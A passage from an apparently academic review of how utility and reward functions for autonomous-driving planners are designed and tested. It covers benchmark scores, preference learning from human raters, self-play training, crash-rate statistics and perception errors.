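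Dang, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveFine*, blame falls in EPDMS more on the planner than on the score. They report that training on PDMS significantly lowers the EPDMS of planners that produce a path by *diffusion*, which means refining random noise step by step. Their own planner, which builds paths from discrete tokens as a language model builds sentences, gained 3.8 points on PDMS and 2.3 on EPDMS. The loss they report for diffusion planners is hard to reconcile with the gains that Zhu and colleagues measured for ReCogDrive, another diffusion planner. The two groups may have used different versions of the scorer, since Dang and colleagues mention that an early version had an error that lowered EPDMS. Like NoRD's result, DriveFine's shows that a planner can gain on PDMS without losing on EPDMS.

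### The same planner under a different controller

Zhu and colleagues also ran five of the planners in a simulator that updates the camera images as the car moves and requests a new plan every half second. They used 288 scenes chosen for difficulty. In one condition, a simulated controller and vehicle followed each plan as well as they could. In the other, called playback, the car moved exactly as planned. The table shows PDMS before and after optimisation.

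| Planner | With controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| TOAD | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

For three of the five models, reinforcement learning improved results with the controller but made them much worse without it. With the controller, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 after training. With playback instead, it rose from 26 to 111.

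When Zhu and colleagues froze Qwen-Drive's first plan, replacing the controller with playback changed the optimised version's score by only half a point. This suggests the later plans were a source of the trouble, though the test doesn't establish how much of the damage they caused. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the optimised version's plans had the car slowing down half a second ahead. But by then a new plan had replaced the old one, and its speed for that moment was 2.2 m/s higher on average, so the car kept going faster even as it planned to slow down.

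The reversal shows that the gains depended on both the planner and the controller. It doesn't show that these planners would be dangerous on the road, because playback lets the car jump to a planned speed, which a real car's inertia prevents. Zhu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause of the reversal. Like the learning algorithm in Booth and colleagues' experiments, the controller is part of the tuning conditions, so a developer who replaces it has to test again. The study also compares published versions, which can differ in more than their rewards. Qwen-Drive's reward, for instance, also included a term for staying close to the recorded human path.

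### Scoring above the human driver

Some planners now beat the human reference on PDMS. Rao and colleagues' planner scored 95.6. The planner behind TOAD scored 94.8 before any search, compared with the 94.55 that Zhu and colleagues give for the recorded human drivers. Lian and colleagues report 95.5 for their system and 94.7 for people, but only when the system refined the human driver's own recorded path. When it refined another planner's path, it scored 91.2, or 94.0 with the best of six attempts.

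In Dang and colleagues' figures, human drivers get full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. With comfort rounded up to 100, the formula gives (5 × 0.875 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.948, which is their overall score. Practically the only way to beat them is therefore to get further in four seconds. Sometimes the human driver will have been dawdling, and at other times he will have slowed for a speed bump or to let someone in, but the score counts all of these as lost progress.

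Lian and colleagues reply that recorded human driving is a poor upper limit for a planner. They show a driver in Singapore on the wrong side of the road, as well as the Las Vegas driver who turned against a traffic light. A planner that only imitates such people may learn to do the same. In scenes where the human driver's EPDMS was below 80, refining the human path raised the average from 50.0 to 60.8. The score for lane keeping rose from 46.2 to 66.5, and the score for compliance with traffic lights rose from 70.4 to 77.5.

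This is a good argument for letting a planner depart from human driving, and for scoring it by EPDMS. The argument is weaker for PDMS, which gives no weight to traffic lights or driving direction, so correcting those faults can't explain why a planner beats the human PDMS. Comfort got worse under both scores. On the poorly driven scenes, consistency between successive plans fell from 56.6 to 49.3. When the system refined DiffusionDrive's paths instead of human ones, PDMS rose by 3.1 points, but the share of plans within the comfort limits fell from 100% to 94.1%.

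The human lead also depends on which scenes are tested. On the 450 difficult ones, Zhu and colleagues measured scores of 89.9 for people and 73.3 for DiffusionDrive's second version. They then replaced the pass-or-fail comfort term with three graded ones, which might have penalized the second version's rougher plans. The second version still scored above the first every time, although its lead shrank by about a third under the strictest grading. It kept its lead because the controller had already smoothed the motion that the new terms measured.

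## Testing the function against people's judgements

A planner can outscore human drivers on a benchmark and still drive in ways that people dislike. To show that one utility function is better than another, a designer needs a standard independent of both, and people's judgement of driving is the natural candidate. Researchers infer that judgement either from how people drive or from which of two drives they choose. A designer can use either kind of data to fit a new function or test an existing one.

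### Inferring the function from human driving

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function under which recorded driving would score well. The usual version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known attributes. A program guesses the weights, computes the best drive under them, compares it with the recorded drive, and adjusts the weights until the two drives have similar attributes.

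Testing the function against people's judgements assumes that drivers roughly maximise expected utility. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) reports that drivers systematically depart from this, particularly when they interact with each other, and that models built on the assumption then mispredict what drivers do.

The method also assumes that drivers know the risks they take. Suppose a driver overtakes to save ten seconds and accepts a one-in-a-million risk of a crash. If he knows the risk, he considers a crash no worse than ten million seconds of delay, or about $56,000 at $20 an hour. If he thinks the manoeuvre is perfectly safe, his choice doesn't show how bad he considers a crash.

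Even a well-informed, rational driver's behaviour is consistent with many utility functions. If he waits six seconds behind a cyclist instead of squeezing past, he shows only that he considers squeezing past at least as bad as a six-second delay. The penalty for squeezing past could be equivalent to ten seconds of delay or ten hours. If he squeezes past on another day to avoid waiting forty seconds, the range narrows to between six and forty seconds. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how the function ranks drives, and an attribute that never varies in the recordings can have any weight. A function that assigns zero reward to everything fits all driving, because it makes every drive equally good.

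Driving logs contain few of the contrasts that would narrow the range. Rao and colleagues point out that a log records one trajectory per scene and contains no information about how good the alternatives would have been. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) add that human demonstrations are realistic but hard to obtain for rare or dangerous situations.

*Inverse reward design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats a hand-written reward as evidence of the true one, and it leaves a similar range of weights possible. If the designer's test settings contained no cyclists, every weight on cyclists explains the written reward equally well, so that weight remains uncertain. But if the designer misjudged the behaviour in the tests, the inferred reward will be wrong.

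### Inferring it from choices

In *preference learning*, people compare two drives and choose the better one. The standard model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns utilities into the probability of each choice:

P(A chosen over B) = e^G(A) / (e^G(A) + e^G(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

Two drives with equal utility each get half the choices. If their utilities differ by 1, the better drive gets 73%, and if they differ by 3, it gets 95%.

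Suppose the car waits six seconds behind a cyclist in clip A and squeezes past in clip B, and 80% of people choose A. The formula then gives G(A) − G(B) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39. If other comparisons show that each second of waiting lowers utility by 0.1, then G(A) is −0.6 and G(B) is about −1.99. Squeezing past is therefore about as bad as waiting 20 seconds, which is a single figure rather than the range given by the driver's behaviour.

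That precision depends on people disagreeing more when two drives are closer in value. But people can agree almost unanimously about something minor, or disagree about something serious because they misread the clip. Both happened in the dataset Helou and colleagues collected.

### What 65 raters thought reasonable

Helou and colleagues, most of whom worked at the driverless-car developer Motional, built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. They showed pairs of videos to 65 people on a crowdsourcing site and asked which drive was more reasonable. Each rater reported having driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and had passed a test on easy pairs. The raters made 40,560 judgements of 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

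The researchers scored each drive by how badly it violated 14 rules and tested whether those scores could predict the crowd's choices. One model combined a rulebook, which experts wrote without seeing the data, with a small decision tree trained on the data to settle the 118 pairs the rulebook left unranked. Another was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The table shows how often each model agreed with the crowd.

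| Share of raters in the majority | Pairs | Random forest | Rulebook with tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 75.7% | 72.4% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| over 90% | 763 | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| **All pairs** | **1,682** | **82.3%** | **78.4%** |

The median rater agreed with the crowd's verdict on 84.1% of pairs, so the random forest did almost as well as a typical person. Logistic regression, which is the choice formula above with a weighted sum of rule violations as G, reached 79.1%. The experts' rulebook was nearly as accurate as the logistic regression, even though the regression learned its weights from the data.

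Accuracy weights every pair equally, which hides the worst errors. In one pair the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 raters chose the drive that hits the vehicle. Both the random forest and the logistic regression ranked the drive that hits the pedestrian higher, a mistake that lowers accuracy by only about 0.06 percentage points. The rulebook got this pair right because it puts pedestrians first. It got another pair wrong, in which all 14 raters accepted going slightly onto the wrong side of the road to avoid passing very close to a vehicle.

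The same data show that a larger utility gap from the choice formula can reflect stronger agreement among raters rather than greater importance. In another pair, 33 of 34 raters preferred a car that passed a pedestrian slowly to one that left more room but went much faster. Taken alone, that vote implies a utility gap of ln(33 / 1) ≈ 3.5. The vote on hitting a pedestrian or a vehicle implies a gap of ln(29 / 5) ≈ 1.8, about half as large. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, which may be why five people chose the drive that hit the pedestrian. Such confusion shrinks the estimated gap just as indifference would.

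The study covers sunny weather on two small maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users don't react to the car. Helou and colleagues also warn that raters can hardly judge comfort or speed from a simulation. The raters' choices still revealed a gap in the rules, none of which required the car to give way to pedestrians at crossings.

In 2025, Waymo introduced a related measure, the rater feedback score, which evaluates a planned path by comparing it with paths that human raters have scored. A planner can therefore do well without copying the recorded driver.

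### A reward model without human raters

Once people have judged enough drives, developers can use those judgements to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts scores for other drives. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model with a billion parameters, but no person rated the drives it learned from. A simulator calculated the five terms of the PDM score, and a rule checked whether the car had followed its directions. A larger AI model, Qwen3.5, scored legality, giving 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. The dataset has about 200,000 samples, including many deliberately bad plans, because ordinary driving logs contain few failures.

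On 5,000 test samples, the reward model was right about collisions 80.6% of the time and about staying on the road 81.2% of the time. Its estimates of progress were off by 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 97.6% accurate on legality, but violations are rare in the training data, so if the test samples are similar, a program that always answered "legal" would also do well. The legality figure also measures agreement with Qwen3.5 rather than with court rulings.

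Chen and colleagues then used the reward model's predictions to train a driving program for the Bench2Drive benchmark, whose scenes were not in the reward model's training data.

| Reward used in training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDM score as the model predicts it | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| PDM score as the simulator calculates it | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
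| Calculated score plus predicted legality and route-following | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The predicted score produced about three quarters of the improvement that the calculated score did, so it is useful where no simulator can calculate the actual score. It was much less useful for choosing among four finished plans, where it raised the average PDM score from 90.3 to 90.5, while a perfect selector would have reached 93.0. Comfort fell by more than half under every reward, so human passengers might not have considered the driving an improvement.

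Explicit, well-defined metrics can still be wrong, though Chen and colleagues argue that preferences alone are insufficient for driving because such metrics govern the task. The PDM score, for example, ranks setting off above standing still until the chance of a crash reaches 42%, and a model that predicted the score perfectly would do the same.

### Measuring agreement with one number

The coefficient that Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025 for comparing a reward function's ranking with a person's is called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*:

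coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. Rescaling the reward or adding a potential-based shaping term doesn't change the coefficient, provided the drives in each pair start from the same situations.

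The paper's driving example scores an arrival at 10, staying parked at 0 and a crash at −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing therefore scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This ranks the gamble above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs of outcomes, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

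Changing the crash score to −91 gives the gamble a score of −0.1 and raises the coefficient to 1, its maximum. But this function still ranks driving above staying parked even when the car crashes on one trip in eleven. The coefficient can detect an undesired risk tolerance only if the person has ranked a gamble with suitable odds.

In the first user study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between reward functions for a small grid-world in which a program must find food and water. They picked the reward function that trained the better program in 65% of cases without the coefficient and in 93% with it. The "expert" ranking of 12 drives came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows that people can use the coefficient but not that it captures a real expert's wishes.

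In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 other practitioners the harder task of tuning eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers judged 148 pairs of clips as the expert. Programs trained on the final rewards landed on the target in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. Programs trained on the simulator's standard reward did so in all attempts. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because one group had only six people and the other five.

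The coefficient also has to be calculated from enough judgements. Twelve drives were sufficient in the grid-world, but *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that in a racing game the coefficient predicted which rewards would succeed only when the set of preferences was large enough. The full set had 400 preferences, while the paper's own design runs collected at most about 40.

### Testing a learned function without knowing the true one

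A designer could also let a program find the weights that maximise agreement instead of tuning them by hand. Muslimani and colleagues did this in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, using 118 comparisons that favoured either aggressive or timid driving. The program learned a collision penalty close to zero from the aggressive set and one of 2.4 from the timid set, compared with the standard 0.5. It fitted both sets of preferences as intended, but a penalty close to zero would be disastrous on a road.

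Their method also discounts pairs in which the option the rater rejected scores much higher than the one they chose, on the theory that such pairs are often rater mistakes. With the sensitivity setting at 1, a pair with a 5-point gap of this kind has almost no influence on the weights (about 0.0002, compared with 0.99 under the usual method). This gives some protection against careless raters, but in driving, a discounted pair could be the only one that shows a pedestrian being hit.

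Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward function without already knowing the true utility function, which would make learning it unnecessary. Helou and colleagues held back some judgements, which tests whether the function predicts choices it wasn't trained on but can't show that those choices should be followed. The aggressive racing reward could pass such a test, because the held-back comparisons would favour collisions too.

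Knox and colleagues suggest their sanity checks as a partial solution for learned functions that nobody can interpret. The checks on preference order and risk tolerance require only the scores of the crash, parked and arrival trajectories, so a designer can run them without interpreting the network. The designer can also check for missing attributes. DriveReward's model, for example, takes in only the view ahead and the car's own motion, so it would give equal scores to two drives that differ only in how hard the driver behind had to brake. A learned function that passes these checks may still score incorrectly anything they don't cover.

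### Why short clips can't settle crash risk

Suppose a designer wants raters to decide whether a car may crash once per 500,000 km or only once per million km. A ten-second clip at 50 km/h covers 139 metres, so about one clip in 3.6 million contains a crash at the higher rate and about one in 7.2 million at the lower rate. Raters who watch a few thousand clips of each car will almost certainly see no crash.

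Deliberately adding crashes to the clips doesn't show how many safe trips would justify the risk of one crash. Nearly everyone will choose the clip without a crash, which confirms only that crashes are bad.

Even if raters could sense the difference in risk, detecting it in their choices would take a very large number of judgements. At the earlier figure of $150,000 per crash, the two cars differ by about 2 cents of expected loss per clip. If 73% of raters choose the better clip when the difference is one dollar, the choice formula predicts that 50.5% will do so when it is 2 cents. Reliably distinguishing that from chance would take about 72,000 judgements of this one comparison, more than the 40,560 in Helou and colleagues' entire dataset.

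Designers could instead state the risks in words. One trip might take ten minutes with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, and the other twelve minutes with a 1 in 200,000 chance. Someone who chooses the slower trip treats a crash as at least as bad as 400,000 minutes of delay, or about $133,000. If the risks were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the same choice would imply a minimum of only about $13,300. Few people can intuitively tell such small probabilities apart, so their answers may depend more on the wording than on a settled view of how bad a crash is.

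Clips are better suited to trade-offs that raters can see, such as waiting behind a cyclist or slowing down near a pedestrian. The weight given to a crash has to come from other sources, such as accident records and official values for preventing deaths and injuries.

### When people disagree

The preference-order check avoids disagreement by using drives that nearly everyone ranks the same way. In Helou and colleagues' data, more than 90% of raters agreed on only 45% of the pairs, and all the raters had learned what is normal on North American roads. Muslimani and colleagues leave disagreement among experts to future work. A designer has at least four ways to handle such disagreement.

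**Averaging** takes account of how much each person cares. Suppose a close pass is as bad as 5 seconds of waiting for the passenger, 1 second for the driver behind and 60 seconds for the cyclist. The average is 22 seconds, so the car waits if the delay is shorter than that. The economist John Harsanyi gave a strong argument for this approach in 1955. He proved that if a group and its members all have preferences that follow expected utility, and the group respects its members' unanimous preferences, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it is hard to show that one person's second matters as much as another's. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, since the cyclist could raise the average to 202 seconds by claiming 600 instead of 60.

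**Voting** removes most of that incentive and needs no common scale. But if the delay is 10 seconds, the passenger and the driver behind outvote the cyclist, who bears the danger. Votes can also go round in a circle. Suppose a car behind a cyclist can wait, squeeze past, or cross the centre line to pass wide:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | pass wide | squeeze past | wait |
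| Cyclist | wait | pass wide | squeeze past |
| Oncoming driver | squeeze past | wait | pass wide |

Passing wide beats squeezing past, squeezing past beats waiting, and waiting beats passing wide, each by two votes to one. No utility function can reproduce this cycle. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes would give all three options the same score, which produces a usable function but doesn't show that the votes conflict.

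Regulation gives the decision to a body that answers to the public. Knox and colleagues accept regulations as one possible source of preferences for testing a utility function. A regulator can protect cyclists who would always be outvoted, and a common rule stops manufacturers from competing by shifting risk onto people outside the car. But regulators rarely supply numbers, and Britain's draft safety principles contain none. Regulators can also be slow to correct a bad figure, and companies may lobby for figures that suit them.

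Making context an input would let the function vary by region or type of vehicle. This suits customs that differ between places, such as how long a driver waits before using the horn, and one car could then adapt when it crosses a border. But repeating Helou and colleagues' study in 20 regions would take more than 800,000 judgements. It could also build a local tolerance for danger into the software. If drivers in one city accept closer passes than drivers in the next, the car would pass closer there, even to a visiting cyclist who never accepted the risk.

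## What a passing function would leave unsolved

Suppose people settled those disagreements and a designer wrote a function that passes all eight checks. It might resemble the earlier dollar-based candidate, which values an arrival at $6 and an average crash at −$150,000, with the missing outcomes added. It would rank finished drives well. To build a good driver from it, a company would still need a program that can learn from such scores, evidence of how often the car crashes, and sensors that can detect the outcomes being scored. The company would also have to predict how other people will respond to the car.

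### Learning from rare crashes

A program that learns by trial and error has to encounter bad results as well as good ones. Suppose it already drives as safely as Americans in their sixties, who have one police-reported crash per 668,000 km. At 50 km/h, with a decision every tenth of a second, that is one crash in about 480 million decisions. After a crash, the program also has to work out which earlier decisions caused it.

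Because crashes are rare, safety improvements are hard to detect from driving data, and a larger crash penalty doesn't help. A software change that halves the crash rate is worth about $1.12 per 10 km trip. But single trips score either about 6 or about −150,000, and with that much variation an engineer would need about 31 million km of driving with each version to detect the improvement reliably. Multiplying the penalty by ten multiplies both the benefit and the variation by ten, so the distance needed stays the same.

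The reward for arriving is common, but it comes only at the end of the trip. With a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, a reward ten minutes away is discounted to about 14% of its value.

One response is to simulate very long distances. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program at Apple on 1.6 billion km in a simulator called Gigaflow. At the crash rate above, that distance would include about 2,400 crashes, though only about 12 fatal ones at the rate for drivers in their thirties. The program learned by *self-play*, with copies of it controlling all the moving road users, up to 150 in each simulated world. Training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

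Even so, the program learned little from most of its experience. The algorithm learns from the difference between the reward it predicted and the reward it got, and that difference is close to zero on a straight road with orderly traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those where an action had turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

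### Three simple rewards and the checks

The Gigaflow reward covers reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, stopping at red lights and stop signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The finished program beat the previous best results on three benchmarks without training on any of them, and it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. Because the weights vary, there is no single function to check. The lane-centring term is also reward shaping, and it isn't in a form guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

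Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, use a reward with one main term, the percentage of the route completed:

reward per step = (percentage completed in the step) × (soft penalty factors) − T

The soft factors lie between 0 and 1 and shrink the reward while, for example, the car is speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts T = 1. The program trained on 300 million steps in the CARLA simulator and scored 64 out of 100 on a benchmark of long routes. The best earlier reinforcement-learning system scored 22, and a hand-written planner with inside knowledge of the test scenarios scored 73.

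The new reward's simplicity helped with training. The earlier system, Roach, adds up rewards for the right speed, position and orientation. Standing still at a red light counts as the right speed, so the car sometimes learned to wait through a green light for the next red one. When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the amount of experience averaged in each update, the program's score fell from 34 points to 2 with Roach's reward but rose from 21 to 38 with the new one.

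The new reward still fails the preference-order check because it ranks crashing halfway above staying parked. Crashing halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, staying parked scores 0 and arriving scores 100. On a 1.5 km route, a threshold of one crash per 112,000 km would require a crash penalty, T, of about 7.5 million. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that a program just starting to learn isn't penalised for setting off, which is the stay-parked objection again.

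*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Gigaflow method for cars that drive from camera images. A small "teacher" program that receives the exact positions of everything nearby learned by self-play over 25 billion steps. A larger "student" program then drove for 150 million steps using simple rendered images and learned to copy the path the teacher would have taken from each situation. In a test with a lighter program, copying the teacher took about 3,000 times fewer steps to reach a given score than reinforcement learning directly from images. After adaptation to real camera images, the student scored 38.5 on a photorealistic benchmark, compared with 35.7 for the same model trained on human driving.

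With the "careful driver" weights, their teacher's reward gives 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 3 + 0.1v for a collision at v metres per second. The other terms for a well-driven trip add up to about 0.05. For a 20-second drive at 10 metres per second, the reward correctly ranks arriving (1) above staying parked (0) and staying parked above crashing (about −4). But driving and staying parked score equally at four arrivals per crash, or one crash every 0.9 km. If the penalty applied again at every step after the crash, that threshold would rise to about 20 km, still far below the drunk teenager's 3,000 km.

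| Reward | Crash | Parked | Arrival | Threshold, km per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | varies | varies | varies | no single value |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 49 | 0 | 100 | none, crash beats parked |
| Rowe and colleagues | −4 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

A lenient reward can still produce a careful driver. In Jaeger and colleagues' reward, a car that crashes halfway loses the 50 points it could still have earned, while a car that slows down loses almost nothing, because only the discount factor penalizes lateness. The best policy therefore avoids crashes even though the crash penalty is tiny. The leniency matters when being safer means giving up something substantial, as when deciding whether to set out in fog. In such cases the reward favors the wrong choice, however well the program has learned to drive.

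Self-play has also worked less well on a smaller scale. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The resulting programs fell short of Gigaflow's performance on two benchmarks, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and ignored stop signs.

Knox and colleagues leave learning from a reward that passes their first three checks as a separate task for future research. A convincing experiment would start with a program that already drives well, train it on a function with a threshold of at least 112,000 km per crash, and show that its score on that function improves. None of these three studies attempts this.

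### Estimating the crash rate

Even if the training works, the company still needs to know whether the car's crash rate is below the threshold. If the true rate is r crashes per km, the chance of driving n km without a crash is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n km without a crash, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n (the *rule of three*).

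The table applies the rule to a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 40 km/h.

| Rate to demonstrate | Crash-free distance needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One crash per 112,000 km | 336,000 km | 3.5 days |
| One crash per 668,000 km | 2 million km | 3 weeks |
| One crash per million km | 3 million km | 1 month |
| One fatal crash per 134 million km | 402 million km | 11.5 years |

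The last row uses the rate for American drivers in their thirties. A single crash along the way raises the multiple from 3 to about 4.7.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show statistically that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They took the human rate to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Estimating the vehicles' own death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

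Driverless taxis have since driven enough miles for researchers to assess how often the more common crashes happen. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January of that year, with a benchmark for human drivers and found markedly fewer injury crashes. The distance is about a fifth of what RAND's calculation requires for deaths, and it comes from a few American cities. The comparison also depends on the accuracy of the human benchmark, because people leave many minor crashes unreported.

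Calculating expected utility requires the average loss per crash as well as the number of crashes. The average loss is hard to estimate because deaths account for $52,000 of the $150,000 in the dollar candidate, yet only about one crash in 273 is fatal. A fleet that has recorded 100 crashes has a 69% chance of having had no fatal one, and the average loss calculated from its own data would then be near $98,000. Software updates make the estimate harder still, because kilometres driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

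Simulated driving is cheap, at under $5 per million km in Gigaflow, but its crashes are hard to interpret. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 collisions that their program had in 44,097 short scenarios based on recorded Waymo drives. In 41.7% of them, the car was already touching something, usually a pedestrian, when the simulation started. In another 55.6%, a simulated driver caused an unavoidable collision, for example by swerving into the car. The researchers judged the other five to be avoidable and the program's fault. The collision rate is therefore one in 236 scenarios if all collisions count, or about one in 8,800 if only those five do.

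A useful advance would be a method that predicts a fleet's crash rate from simulation and near misses before the fleet has driven far enough to measure it. The developers would have to publish its predictions beforehand, and the predictions would have to hold for several software versions, including a bad one.

### Perceiving what the function counts

A planner chooses a manoeuvre by applying the utility function to the scene that the sensors detect. If they miss a pedestrian, the planner calculates no harm from driving through the place where she is standing. The function may score the finished drive correctly, but by then the car could have hit her.

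Keeping uncertain detections helps only if their probabilities are accurate. Suppose the detector gives a 2% chance that a shape ahead is a pedestrian. At the earlier figure of $625,000 for hitting someone at 50 km/h, driving on has an expected cost of $12,500, while losing five seconds by braking costs the passenger about 3 cents. A planner that discards every detection below 50% would drive on. But if delay were the only cost of braking, braking would score higher whenever the chance exceeded about 1 in 22 million, so a detector that assigned a one-in-a-million chance to every shadow would make the car brake for every shadow.

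Developers usually train detectors to label as many objects correctly as possible, so a missed car in a distant side street can count as much as a missed car straight ahead. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a rulebook to decide which errors matter. They placed an image detector in a simulated car in CARLA, with a controller designed to break no rules when given correct information. Four rules measured the squared speed at a collision, the shortfall in following distance, unnecessary braking and failure to make progress. When a wrong detection led to a violation, training pushed the detector towards the correct label, more strongly for worse violations.

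They trained one version on detection accuracy, one on the rulebook and one on both, all in clear weather. The table gives the total violation scores on a new map, and the accuracy on objects that the rules depend on.

| Training signal | Violations, clear | Violations, fog | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | 105.6 | 479.3 | 54% | 25% |
| Rulebook | 76.5 | 129.4 | 84% | 63% |
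| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 | 78% | 69% |

In clear weather, the rulebook version was less accurate than the first version on objects that the rules don't cover (58% against 66%), so its focus had partly shifted to the objects they do cover. This was intended, but it also carries gaps in the rules into the car's perception. These rules cover only objects ahead in the car's own lane. A child on the pavement who is about to run out doesn't affect the score until she is in the road, so the training doesn't reward detecting her sooner. The totals also add squared speeds to metres without weights, and the collision rule treats a pedestrian and a lorry alike. Fan and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

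The three studies of simple rewards mostly avoid the problem. Jaeger and colleagues' program receives the true positions of other road users, and Gigaflow's receives nearby positions and speeds with some noise added. Rowe and colleagues confront it. When they adapted a simpler version of their student to real images, they trained its vision to produce the same internal description of a scene from a real image as from a rendered one. Without that step, the student's benchmark score fell from 33.2 to 18.5, although its planner was unchanged. They also note that the teacher may react to something the student cannot see, such as a car hidden behind a van, and that copying the teacher cannot supply the missing information.

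Progress here would mean repeating Fan and colleagues' result on real recordings, with a function that covers people beside the road as well as in it. The test should use evidence from outside the car to find objects that the car's sensors missed.

### When other people adapt

The drives a policy produces depend partly on how other people behave. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, more of them will step out in front of the cars. This changes the policy's expected utility even though the utility function stays the same.

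Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cautious car stops for anyone who steps into the road, and each stop takes ten seconds. While such cars are rare, someone steps out on 5% of passes, for an average delay of half a second. Once people trust the cars, someone steps out on 50% of passes, and the average delay rises to five seconds. A more assertive policy loses the equivalent of two seconds on every pass, counting both delay and added risk, and pedestrians keep waiting for the car to go by. The cautious policy would therefore do better in a trial with a few cars but worse for the passengers of a large fleet.

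The result changes again if the function counts pedestrians' time. Suppose each person who steps out saves 15 seconds of waiting. With a large fleet, the cautious policy then gains 7.5 seconds per pass for pedestrians and loses five for passengers, so it scores better than the assertive one. But people who have learned to step out may also do so in front of a human driver who isn't looking, and be injured. No utility function that scores one drive at a time will count that injury against the earlier drives that led them to form the habit.

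Current benchmarks can hardly measure such effects. In Rowe and colleagues' training, pedestrians and cyclists follow recorded paths whatever the car does. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' program had 15 collisions on the nuPlan benchmark, four of them because a simulated pedestrian walked into a car that had stopped or was taking evasive action. Scores change when other vehicles react even crudely to traffic. Jaeger and colleagues replayed recorded human drives on nuPlan, which scored 93.5 on average when the other vehicles also followed their recordings and 80.3 when simulated drivers controlled those vehicles and reacted to traffic.

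Self-play lets road users adapt to one another, but they adapt to copies of the same program. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that such programs can settle on conventions that are effective but alien to people. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise warns that they may be unable to coordinate safely with human drivers. The Tartu programs relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Too little confidence in others also causes trouble. In the hardest scenes of their photorealistic benchmark, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, Rowe and colleagues' car gave way and often got stuck.

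Researchers have tried to correct this by adjusting the reward and randomising the simulation, which Cornelisse and colleagues call brittle and labour-intensive. Adjusting the reward also brings back trial-and-error design. Cornelisse and colleagues instead add a small amount of human driving data and leave the reward unchanged. *SPACeR* takes its signal of human-like behaviour from a large traffic model. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different movements, goals and rewards, whereas in Gigaflow even pedestrians move according to the equations for a vehicle. All of these methods may make simulated people more realistic, but human data recorded before driverless cars became common can't show how people behave once they are used to them.

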